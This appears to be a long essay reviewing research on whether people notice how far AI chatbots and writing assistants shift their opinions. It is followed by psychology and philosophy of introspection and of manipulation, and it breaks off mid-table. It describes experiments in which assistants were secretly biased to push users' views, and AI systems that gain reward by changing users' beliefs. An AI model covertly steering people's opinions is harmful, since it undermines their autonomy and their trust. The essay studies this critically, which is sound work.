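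The imagined judgements are much more informative. Because participants were randomly assigned to the advice they read, the two groups should have contained the same share of people who would approve without any advice. If everyone could correctly work out what they would have thought without it, the imagined judgements would have been the same in both groups, at 50 percent in the example. In the experiment they differed significantly in all four comparisons (two dilemmas, with the advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor). Either the advice changed more judgements than people reported, or some of the people who reported a change had not been influenced by it.

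This design needs no baseline rating, so participants had no earlier answer to remember and repeat. It also avoids a weakness of the change question, because someone who says "I would have decided the same" to express conviction still gives a judgement that researchers can compare across groups. But without a group that read no advice, the experiment cannot show how far each kind of advice moved people from their own view. A yes-or-no judgement also misses smaller effects, such as when advice makes someone more certain of a decision she would have made anyway.

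The study's exclusions are a more serious problem. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their advisor and what it had advised. This removed inattentive participants, but it may also have removed people who rejected the advice and later remembered it as agreeing with them. Excluding them would make the remaining participants' judgements, both actual and imagined, agree with the advice more often than those of the full sample.

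The failure also does not seem to be limited to AI. Participants who thought the advice came from a moral advisor were no better at judging what they would have thought without it. Krügel and colleagues also asked about the other participants, and only 67 percent said the others would have made the same judgement without advice, so people suspected influence in others more readily than in themselves.

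### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early language model, and suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

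Afterwards, 45 percent of participants who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. About 34 percent of participants who already shared the assistant's opinion agreed that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", compared with about 20 percent of those who did not share its opinion.

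Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the influence. As with the trolley problems, though, these percentages are hard to compare with the shift in answers. A rise from 35 to 45 percent means that the assistant changed the answer of at least one person in ten. It may have changed many more, so a fifth to a third of users could be about the right number to report an effect. The question also combines two things, since an assistant can inspire someone's argument without changing her opinion.

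Jakesch and colleagues collected a better measure in the same experiment, though for another purpose. They did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people who state a position may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the task. The groups' earlier opinions should have been equal on average, but the assistant also shifted participants' recollections of them, by 0.14 standard deviations.

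If that figure compares people who had an assistant with those who wrote alone, their recollections moved about two-thirds as far as their opinions. They would then have noticed about a third of the change, much like the students who read about spanking. If it compares the two assistants with each other, the corresponding difference in opinion is about 0.41, and participants would have noticed about two-thirds of the change. Both estimates are rough, since answers to the two questions may have had different spreads, but both imply that people noticed only part of the change.

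Several of the same researchers then ran two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). The first, with 1,485 participants, was about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote an essay alone, a second wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and a third saw the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect.

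Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users selected themselves, so they are not strictly comparable with the group that wrote alone. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the users who accepted nothing would have started further from its position, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

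The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's views changed as well as compare groups. Participants who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

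Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Their denials are less plausible than those in the 2023 experiment because the shift was larger. The average shift was half a point, which means that about half of the users moved if nobody moved by more than one point on the scale. But fewer people moving several points each could produce the same average, so the share who denied influence does not show how many of them were wrong.

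The researchers expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the bias, so in the second experiment they warned some participants before the task and told others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift. In other studies, however, perceived bias weakened persuasion in conversations about economics (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*), and warnings helped when people classified tissue samples with a faulty AI (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*). But a message about an assistant's bias doesn't tell users whether their own opinions have changed, so a user who fully accepts it may still think hers hasn't and see nothing to correct.

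### Moral judgements and a weak test of awareness

Some researchers infer unawareness without asking people about influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

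The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness, and was 4.67 two weeks later, though only 26 of the people who completed the follow-up had heard that argument. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

Teng and colleagues write that participants remained unaware of the attempt to persuade them. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Nobody asked participants whether their judgement had changed, whether the chatbot had caused the change, or whether it had been trying to persuade them.

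Ratings of how likeable or convincing a chatbot is are poor substitutes for asking people whether their own views changed, because they describe the chatbot and can differ from its actual influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that people who began further from an AI's advice moved further towards it but judged the advice less correct. They also cite an experiment by Eder and colleagues in which people rated chatbots that already agreed with them as the most persuasive, although those chatbots changed their opinions least.

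The comparison is also too small to show that the ratings were equal. The gap in likeability was about 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings, and its margin of error extends to about 0.5, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that has been discussing pets, so similar scores may not mean the same thing.

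Regression to the mean could explain part of the measured changes. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, as regression would. The acts paired with neutral chats included both high and low first ratings, so regression in the two directions would cancel out in their average. The 47 people who completed the follow-up gave an average first rating of 6.06. If ratings of the same act two weeks apart correlate at 0.75, regression alone would lower an average of 7.48 to about 7.13 and raise an average of 3.19 to about 3.91, roughly half the observed change in each direction. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation. Their findings depend heavily on that analysis, particularly the claim that the effect grew over two weeks, because regression also grows as ratings become less closely correlated.

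The published effect sizes are also inconsistent. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. For the overall comparison between the two kinds of chat, the article reports an effect of 0.181 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.49 by the usual formula for paired measurements. With 53 participants and these discrepancies, the experiment offers tentative evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgements for two weeks and almost no evidence about whether people notice.

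### When people do report being influenced

Rahman and colleagues asked about influence directly. They had 240 American investors rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. Before the chat, the researchers assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their occupation, age, income, household and values. For the other half, it argued from the same evidence without these details. Each ranking was equally common in both halves.

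| Measure | Arguments not tied to personal circumstances | Arguments tied to personal circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Reported influence (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Judged the AI's ranking correct (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Rated quality of the responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the personalised arguments changed people's beliefs more, and those who received them also reported more influence. Both groups gave the chatbot almost the same ratings for being correct, trustworthy and likeable. Researchers who infer awareness from such ratings alone would have found no sign that participants noticed the influence.

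These participants had more help noticing a change than most people who talk with a chatbot. The screen showed their first ranking next to the AI's throughout the conversation, and the transcript stayed visible while they ranked the companies again. This largely spared them from having to remember what they had thought before, which is where the students and voters in the memory studies went wrong. A change in how someone ranks three companies is also easier to see than a shift of a few points on a slider.

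Participants may also have inferred from the chatbot's behaviour that it influenced them, without noticing any change in their own opinions. They noticed the personal details, rating how tailored the advice seemed at an average of 5.57 on a seven-point scale with personalised arguments and 3.39 without. Someone who sees a chatbot mention her job and income in every reply may conclude that it influenced her, whether or not she felt her opinion move. In this experiment, her conclusion would be correct on average.

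Another result suggests that how much influence people reported was only loosely related to how far they moved. Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's had more room to move and did move further, with a correlation of .40. But starting distance had a correlation of only .12 with reported influence, which could be due to chance. If distance affects reports only through movement, these figures imply a correlation of about .3 between movement and reported influence, with a margin of error from zero to about .6. The true correlation could also be higher than .3 if people who already agreed with the AI, and so didn't move, reported influence because it confirmed their choice.

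Less experienced investors reported more influence than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). They also moved further on average (1.40 against 0.96), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This again fits the idea that people have some sense of being influenced, though inexperienced investors might also expect to be influenced and answer accordingly.

People sometimes acknowledge that an AI affected them, at least on a topic where changing their mind is not embarrassing. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, 79 percent of the chatbot group said that recycling or public transport had become more important to them. All three formats in the experiment presented the same five arguments and facts, so the chatbot's higher figure reflects how people received the material. But 79 percent is only 11 of 14 people, and the researchers did not measure attitudes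 on the same scale before and after, so it is unclear whether the chatbot changed more minds or only made more people feel that they had changed.

The same participants' reports of learning show how such a feeling can mislead. On a five-point scale, the essay group rated how much they had learned at 4.07 on average, and the game group at 3.30. In a quiz a day later, however, the essay group remembered an average of 2.07 of the five facts, and the game group 2.60. The chatbot group scored highest on both measures, with 4.29 and 2.93. The sample was so small that the differences in quiz scores could be due to chance, so they do not prove that people misjudged the game. Still, the essay group felt they had learned much more than the game group did, and they did not remember more.

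### Why averages across conditions say little about individuals

The most impressive agreement between people's reports and measured effects comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In its two experiments, chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to support and sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants' average sense of having learned something correlated at 0.87 with effects on attitudes across 15 experimental conditions, which combined five AI models with three sets of instructions.

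This kind of correlation compares averages across conditions, so it doesn't show that the people who reported learning the most also changed their views the most. Some of the instructions told the chatbot to provide facts about the issue, which could make participants report more learning and also raise support for the petition. That would be enough to make the two averages rise and fall together.

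A small calculation shows how different the two correlations can be. Suppose that differences between conditions make up 2 percent of the variation in reported learning and 2 percent of the variation in attitude change, and that the other 98 percent lies between people in the same condition. Suppose also that, within each condition, reported learning has nothing to do with how far a person moved. The correlation across all individuals is then

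0.87 × √0.02 × √0.02 + 0 × √0.98 × √0.98 ≈ 0.02

even though the correlation across conditions is still 0.87. Two percent is an assumption, but it is probably not far off, because the instructions in the second experiment differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation in their effect on support for the petition. Averaging over hundreds of people removes nearly all the variation between individuals, and that variation is what matters for whether a person knows her own mind.

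Given the correlation across conditions, people could know their individual change quite well or not at all. To find out which, researchers would have to correlate reported change with measured change among people in the same condition, and allow for the noise in each person's before–after difference.

The question also asked whether participants had learned new information, which is different from changing their view, and this may be why their answers did not predict what they did. In the first experiment, reported learning correlated at −0.15 with effects on petition signing, about the same as in the second. Instructions to provide facts about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although even they raised signing by 16 percentage points. The experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, so a moderate correlation in either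 direction is still possible, and in the second experiment the strategies' effects on signing were too similar for any measure to predict them well. Still, people who judge an AI's influence by how much they learned have no good reason to think they would notice its influence on their actions.

### Misreading which side the AI took

Many people do not know what an AI was arguing for, though knowing would help them tell whether it had influenced them. In the 2023 writing experiment, independent raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the opinion the researchers had given it. Yet only 10 percent of participants who shared that opinion said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30 percent said so, and more than half still called it balanced.

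Some of these participants may have meant only that the suggestions were reasonable, since the question asked about both qualities at once. But that makes it harder to explain the difference between the groups. Apparently a one-sided text looks more even-handed to people who agree with it. The participants who saw no slant were therefore disproportionately people who already leaned the assistant's way, and it could only push them further in that direction.

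Jakesch and colleagues grouped participants by the opinions they recalled holding before the task, but the assistant had shifted those recollections. Someone who began as a critic of social media, adopted the favourable assistant's view and then remembered having always held it would be counted as having agreed from the start. Some of the people who supposedly shared the assistant's opinion may therefore have been persuaded by it, which would help explain why that group reported more influence than people who did not share its opinion.

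In the trolley experiment, 59 percent of the 1,851 people recruited failed even to identify the source of the advice, whether it had argued for or against the sacrifice, or both, although they had read it only minutes before. The article does not report how many got the side wrong and how many only the source. Many may have given little attention to a five-minute survey that paid $1.25. But someone who wrongly remembers the advice as opposing the sacrifice will look for influence in the wrong direction, and if she tries to correct for it, she will move further towards the advice.

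### Noticing influence and judging its size

People can conclude that an AI influenced them without remembering what they thought before. They can infer it from the conversation, for example because the chatbot argued for one side, told them things they had not known, or kept mentioning their job. To judge how far their view moved, they have to remember their earlier view or imagine what they would think now if the conversation had never taken place.

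The evidence that people notice influence at all is moderately good. In the investment experiment, the group that moved further reported more influence, and in the writing experiments some users said the assistant had changed their thinking or their argument. But most of these studies cannot separate noticing from guessing. Jakesch and colleagues asked about influence only among people who had used a biased assistant. Of those whose assistant disagreed with them, 20 percent said it had changed their thinking. If 15 percent would have said the same about a neutral assistant, most of that 20 percent would be reporting something other than the bias. Teng and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot, and could have asked the same question about both.

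There is less evidence on whether people can tell how much an AI moved them, and it is less favourable. A rating of influence from 1 to 7 cannot be converted into points of attitude change. In the AI experiments described here, the only answers that allow an estimate are the judgements that Krügel and colleagues asked people to imagine and the earlier opinions that Jakesch and colleagues asked them to recall. In both cases, the answers still reflected part of the AI's influence, which people attributed to themselves.

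A person can therefore be right that an AI influenced her and still be wrong about what she would otherwise think. The woman whose support for the congestion charge went from 50 to 61 might agree that the chatbot had influenced her. But if she tried to undo that influence by returning to the view she remembers, she would go back only to 58.

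## Why being persuaded is hard to observe from the inside

Suppose the chatbot convinced the woman that a congestion charge would take cars off the road, so that buses would run faster and poorer residents, who mostly travel by bus, would gain the most. A month later, she tells a colleague why she supports the charge and mentions the buses first. She thinks of the argument as her own, and in a sense it is, because she understands it and could defend it. Research in psychology, philosophy and communication offers four explanations of why she might not notice that it came from a chatbot. These explanations predict different awareness gaps, and almost none of the evidence for them involves AI.

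### Reporting a plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they pick a cause that seems plausible, using the same general theories about behaviour that an onlooker would use. They are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 male students memorised word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt particular answers in a later word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,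 that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. Many of the others may have been right to report no effect, since about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. But the reports did not match the pairs' estimated influence. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an effect by the estimated number the pair had influenced, and the results ranged from 0 to 244 percent. Some of that spread must be due to chance, because with 81 students an average pair influenced about eight people at most.

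In another experiment, students made the opposite error, reporting an influence that the researchers could not detect. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Neither passage made a detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. The scene may have been so harrowing that the ratings had little room to rise, and asking students how a passage affected them suggests that it did.

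If Nisbett and Wilson are right, felt change depends on how persuasive people think such a conversation would be, and matches actual change only when that guess is good. Suppose everyone assumes that ten minutes with a chatbot moves people by about 5 points. They will report 5 points whether they moved by 11 or not at all, so the awareness gap will be −6 points in the first case and +5 in the second. Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished experiment that found a similar pattern. For each of three studies, students heard how one person had behaved and then guessed the average behaviour. The single case affected some of their guesses greatly and others not at all, but they reported relying on it moderately every time.

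This would also fit the difference between the writing assistants, whose influence most users denied, and the investment chatbot, whose users reported more influence when it kept mentioning their job and income. Advice about one's own finances is a much more plausible reason for changing one's mind than an autocomplete suggestion.

### Looking at the charge instead of the belief

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. In his example, quoted in Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), a person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers the same things as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because a person looks through the belief to its subject.

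Richard Moran connects transparency with being a rational agent. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Edward Mark, illustrates Moran's view with an example. A guest at a dinner party answers "what will I eat?" by learning what the host is cooking, whereas a customer in a restaurant answers it by deciding. For Moran, "what do I believe?" is more like the customer's question, because a person answers it by making up her mind about what is true.

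So when the woman asks herself whether she believes the charge would help poorer residents, she thinks about buses and concludes that it would. She can't tell from this answer when she came to think so or who suggested it. A belief she has held for ten years and one she formed ten minutes ago both seem to her to be facts about buses. Evans and Moran were not writing about persuasion, but an objection to their idea is relevant here. Critics argue that a fact about the world is not evidence about anyone's mind. If they are right, it is also not evidence about how or when someone formed a belief.

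Gertler argues that the method can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. Someone asked "Do you believe that it is raining?" may look out of the window and form a belief she did not have a moment earlier. Gertler compares this with finding out whether your toes are wiggling by wiggling them. To find out what she believed before the question, she must use only the evidence she had then.

This restriction is hard for a persuaded person to follow. To work out what she thought before the chat, the woman would have to consider the charge using only what she knew then, but she now also knows the argument about buses. She can leave it out only if she remembers that it came from the chatbot. She would have to do the same to answer the counterfactual question of what she would think without the conversation.

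If people relied on transparency alone, they would feel no change. An actual change of 11 points would produce an awareness gap of −11, and the gap would be just as large if a newspaper or a friend had persuaded them. But people report some change, so they must also use other information, such as a memory of something they said earlier. Transparency also cannot explain why people report influence that did not occur, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did. And it applies more naturally to the belief that buses would run faster than to a rating on a slider, because the woman cannot work out whether her support is 58 or 61 by thinking about buses.

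### Searching one's thoughts for bias

The woman may suspect that the chatbot biased her and go over her thoughts about the charge to check. She finds that she considered buses, journey times and poorer residents, all of which are relevant, and concludes that she judged the matter fairly.

The psychologist Emily Pronin, who has studied this kind of self-examination, coined the term *bias blind spot* for people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. On *Mind Reading 2.0*, from the radio programme and podcast Hidden Brain, she describes studies that used neutral terms to present biases such as assuming that an attractive person is good at everything. Participants recognised this habit in other people but said they had it much less themselves.

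*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main reasons for this, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. People are convinced that they see things as they are, and they rely heavily on introspection when looking for bias in themselves, although bias tends to operate outside awareness. This reliance is called the *introspection illusion*. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), participants gave more weight to introspection than to behaviour when they assessed their own bias, but not when they assessed other people's. The woman might similarly judge her colleague by what he said before and after a conversation, but herself by how her reasoning felt.

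People also apply the double standard to social influence. *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007) reports five studies in which people saw others as more conforming than themselves in matters ranging from purchases to political views. This held both for general descriptions of social influence and for specific cases involving specific peers. A wish to look good did not fully explain this difference, and attention to introspection also played a part. At least one of the studies had a small, narrow sample of 40 Princeton students, as Plowman notes in a student thesis, *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?* (2025).

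The introspection illusion predicts a negative awareness gap, particularly when the influence takes the form of good reasons. Finding an argument about buses among her thoughts reassures the woman because it looks like part of an honest assessment of the charge. If she searched more carefully, she would find more such reasons and might become more confident that her view had not changed. But participants in the studies answered questions about bias and conformity, which are faults. The woman could deny that the chatbot biased her and still readily agree that it changed her mind with a good argument, so these results do not directly measure felt change.

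### Expecting other people to be swayed

A related idea from communication research is the *third-person effect*, the tendency to expect media messages to influence other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. The woman might worry that chatbots will sway gullible voters but believe she reached her own view of the charge through careful thought. The trolley experiment found a difference of this kind.

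A difference between people's estimates for themselves and for others doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points on average. If they believe it moved them by 4 points and others by 10, they are right about others and have an awareness gap of −6. If they believe it moved them by 10 and others by 16, they have no gap and are wrong only about others. The third-person effect is 6 points in both cases. Pronin notes that people sometimes overestimate bias in human judgement generally, so the second case is plausible. The effect therefore implies a negative awareness gap only if people's estimates for others are roughly right or too low, and researchers must measure actual change to know whether they are.

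### What the critics object to

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), an early critique of Nisbett and Wilson's article, called its review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded some of this. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, although they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would work. They also accepted that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

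Much of the later argument concerns a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend these shoppers with an argument they credit to Smith and Miller (1978). People tend to inspect such items from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before, she will end up with the rightmost pair. She chose by comparing quality, so she is correct to give quality as her reason. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that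 the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

Newell and Shanks distinguish a decision's proximal cause, which triggers it at the time, from a distal cause further back. A diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy. She may have forgotten that her mother told her so years ago, but the belief is still her reason for ordering it. Similarly, the woman's belief about buses may be exactly why she supports the charge, even though the belief came from the chatbot. If her colleague asks why she supports it, she can truthfully cite that belief.

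This is a good defence of her introspection, but the awareness gap remains, because a distal cause can produce all of the actual change. If the woman would have stayed at 50 without the chatbot, the conversation raised her support by 11 points, even if she accurately reports the reason she now has. Similarly, rearranging the pairs in the stockings study would have changed many people's choices, and the shoppers did not know this.

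Newell and Shanks also set four requirements for testing whether people are aware of an influence. Answers should not be distorted by, for example, a wish to please the experimenter. Questions should concern information that bears on the decision, be asked as soon as possible after the decision, and provide the same cues that were present when the person decided. They reviewed several areas of research by these standards and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions. Replying to the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the measures but argue that the review understates the evidence.

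### When people know how they chose

Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of introspection. A person shows genuine awareness only if her explanation is more accurate than one from an observer given only a general description of the situation. Nisbett and Bellows applied this test by having women read a job application from a would-be crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their judgments.

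The women's average reports of how the details affected their judgements correlated with the details' real effects at .94 for intelligence, but at −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. Observers who had never seen an application were about as accurate as the women, and their answers correlated with the women's at .77 to .99.

Each of these correlations compares only five numbers, one for each detail. With so few, a correlation of .14 has a margin of error from about −.85 to .91, so the low correlations cannot establish that the women knew nothing. Each woman also judged just one application, so the researchers could estimate what influenced the group on average but not any individual. If one woman gave weight to good looks and another did not, both could have known this about themselves, and averaging would have hidden that they were right.

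Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided this by having each person make 100 choices. In two studies people chose between homes to rent, and in a third between films. Tables described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in the two home studies and .57 in the film study.

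About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately. Without them, the average correlations were still .75 and .82 for homes, and .52 for films. In a separate study, 147 decision scientists predicted how accurate the reports about homes would be. Their average guess was .44, and only three guessed .80 or higher. The people making the choices were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17 percent expected from random guessing.

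Observers provided the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. Their average correlations were about .63 for homes and .32 for films, compared with .80 and .57 for the choosers themselves. The choosers therefore knew something that their choices did not reveal. They could have known it from experience, such as having hated living in a small flat, rather than from observing their thoughts. But people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

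The task made introspection easier than usual because the attributes appeared in explicit tables and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that influence them less openly. Accuracy varied greatly between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures, including how introspective people considered themselves, explained much of this variation.

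Other studies suggest that how people are asked about their decisions affects how much insight they show. In one described by Newell and Shanks, 13 stockbrokers rated how important different factors were when they selected stocks, and the ratings correlated at only .34 with the weights inferred from their decisions. In another, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of different doctors' weights and picked the three most like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Some of the doctors evidently recognised their way of deciding, though they might have found it difficult to describe.

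### Knowing a reason and knowing where it came from

People are best at recognizing an influence on their judgment when it is explicit, plausible as a cause and still in mind. They are worst at recognizing influences that seem irrelevant, such as an item's position on a table, and influences they have forgotten. But even the accurate reports in Morris and colleagues' studies were about the weights people had been using, which the researchers assumed stayed the same throughout the task. Participants did not have to say whether a weight had changed or what had changed it.

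A conversation with a chatbot resembles these choices in that the arguments are in plain words and the person pays attention to them. Right after the chat, the woman should be fairly good at saying which arguments support her view. She might report correctly that faster buses are now her main reason for favouring the charge, but still believe that her support rose by 3 points when it rose by 11, because she doesn't know how little the buses mattered to her before.

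People can track changes in their own judgement if they report on it as they go. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) in which the usefulness of different clues changed while participants made predictions. Participants adapted, and their reports of how much they relied on each clue reflected the change. The design built on earlier work in which people rated their reliance on every trial. People who give ratings throughout don't have to reconstruct an earlier state of mind, which they would have to do when looking back on a conversation.

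Dialogue can also make it harder for people to tell the chatbot's reasoning from their own. If the chatbot asks the woman how she gets to work and she replies that her bus is always late, she has supplied part of the argument herself. A month later she may remember the late bus but forget who connected it to the charge. Nisbett and Wilson similarly expected people's explanations to become less accurate with time, because people cannot name a cause they have forgotten. Researchers who ask about influence straight after a chat may therefore be asking when people are most likely to recognise it.

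Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that could be adapted to test this more directly. Researchers would change how people make a choice, in a way that is hard to guess, then ask them how their approach had changed. To study persuasion, participants could choose repeatedly between transport policies that differ in cost, bus speed and air quality, talk with a chatbot that argues that bus speed is important, and then choose again. They would report how much weight they gave each factor before and after the conversation, and observers who had read the transcript would guess those weights. If participants were more accurate than the observers about the later weights but not the earlier ones, that would mean they know their present reasons from the inside but reconstruct the change much as an outsider does.

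## Telling persuasion from manipulation

If the woman accepts that the chatbot changed her view of the congestion charge, she still has to judge whether the influence was fair. She has nothing to correct if the chatbot gave her a good reason to favour the charge, but she may want her old view back if it manipulated her.

*Manipulation* is, roughly, influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting weaknesses in judgement. Philosophers disagree about the details, which determine what she would have to find out to tell whether she was manipulated. On most accounts, she would need facts about the chatbot, such as whom it was working for or what it left out, and she cannot learn those by examining her own thoughts.

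### Rival accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that very few kinds of influence would meet this definition. Exaggerating a plan's benefits to a friend, or making the friend feel guilty for disliking it, gives the friend something to think about, but most people would still call it manipulation.

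Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers framing effects. For example, patients may be more willing to have an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate, without realising that the wording affected them. It does not cover guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Other philosophers therefore say that the manipulator hides the intention, not the influence, but this does not cover nagging either, because a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the intention obvious.

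A different approach focuses on how the influence affects someone's reasoning. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and accepts that the target may reason perfectly well throughout.

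On a closely related view, manipulation is a kind of trickery. A liar tricks people into a false belief, and a manipulator may also trick them into excessive guilt, or into paying too much attention to something that hardly matters. Claudia Mills thinks a manipulator offers reasons he knows to be bad. Other philosophers who hold this view say the reasons must be bad in fact, whatever he thinks of them.

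Some manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as one of several forms of manipulation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a system's choices to the things they affect and on to its reward. If a path to the reward runs through a person's beliefs or behavior, the system can increase its reward by changing them. A recommender system, for example, may gain from making its users more predictable, even if nobody designed it to.

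*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining terms in the European Union's AI law, defines a system as intending a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Under this definition, intent does not require a mind like a human's. The proposal treats covertness as a useful but unreliable sign of manipulation, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

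### Two test cases

Two versions of the woman's conversation show where these accounts differ. In the first, the company that would supply the cameras for the congestion charge has secretly paid for the chatbot. Everything the chatbot tells her about buses is true, but it leaves out the evidence that small shops would lose customers. In the second, a chatbot with no stake in the matter tells her that a similar charge halved childhood asthma in another city. The claim is false, but nobody meant to mislead her.

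| Account of manipulation | True argument, hidden motive | False argument, offered sincerely | What she would have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she could not easily discover the omission | Probably not | What the chatbot left out |
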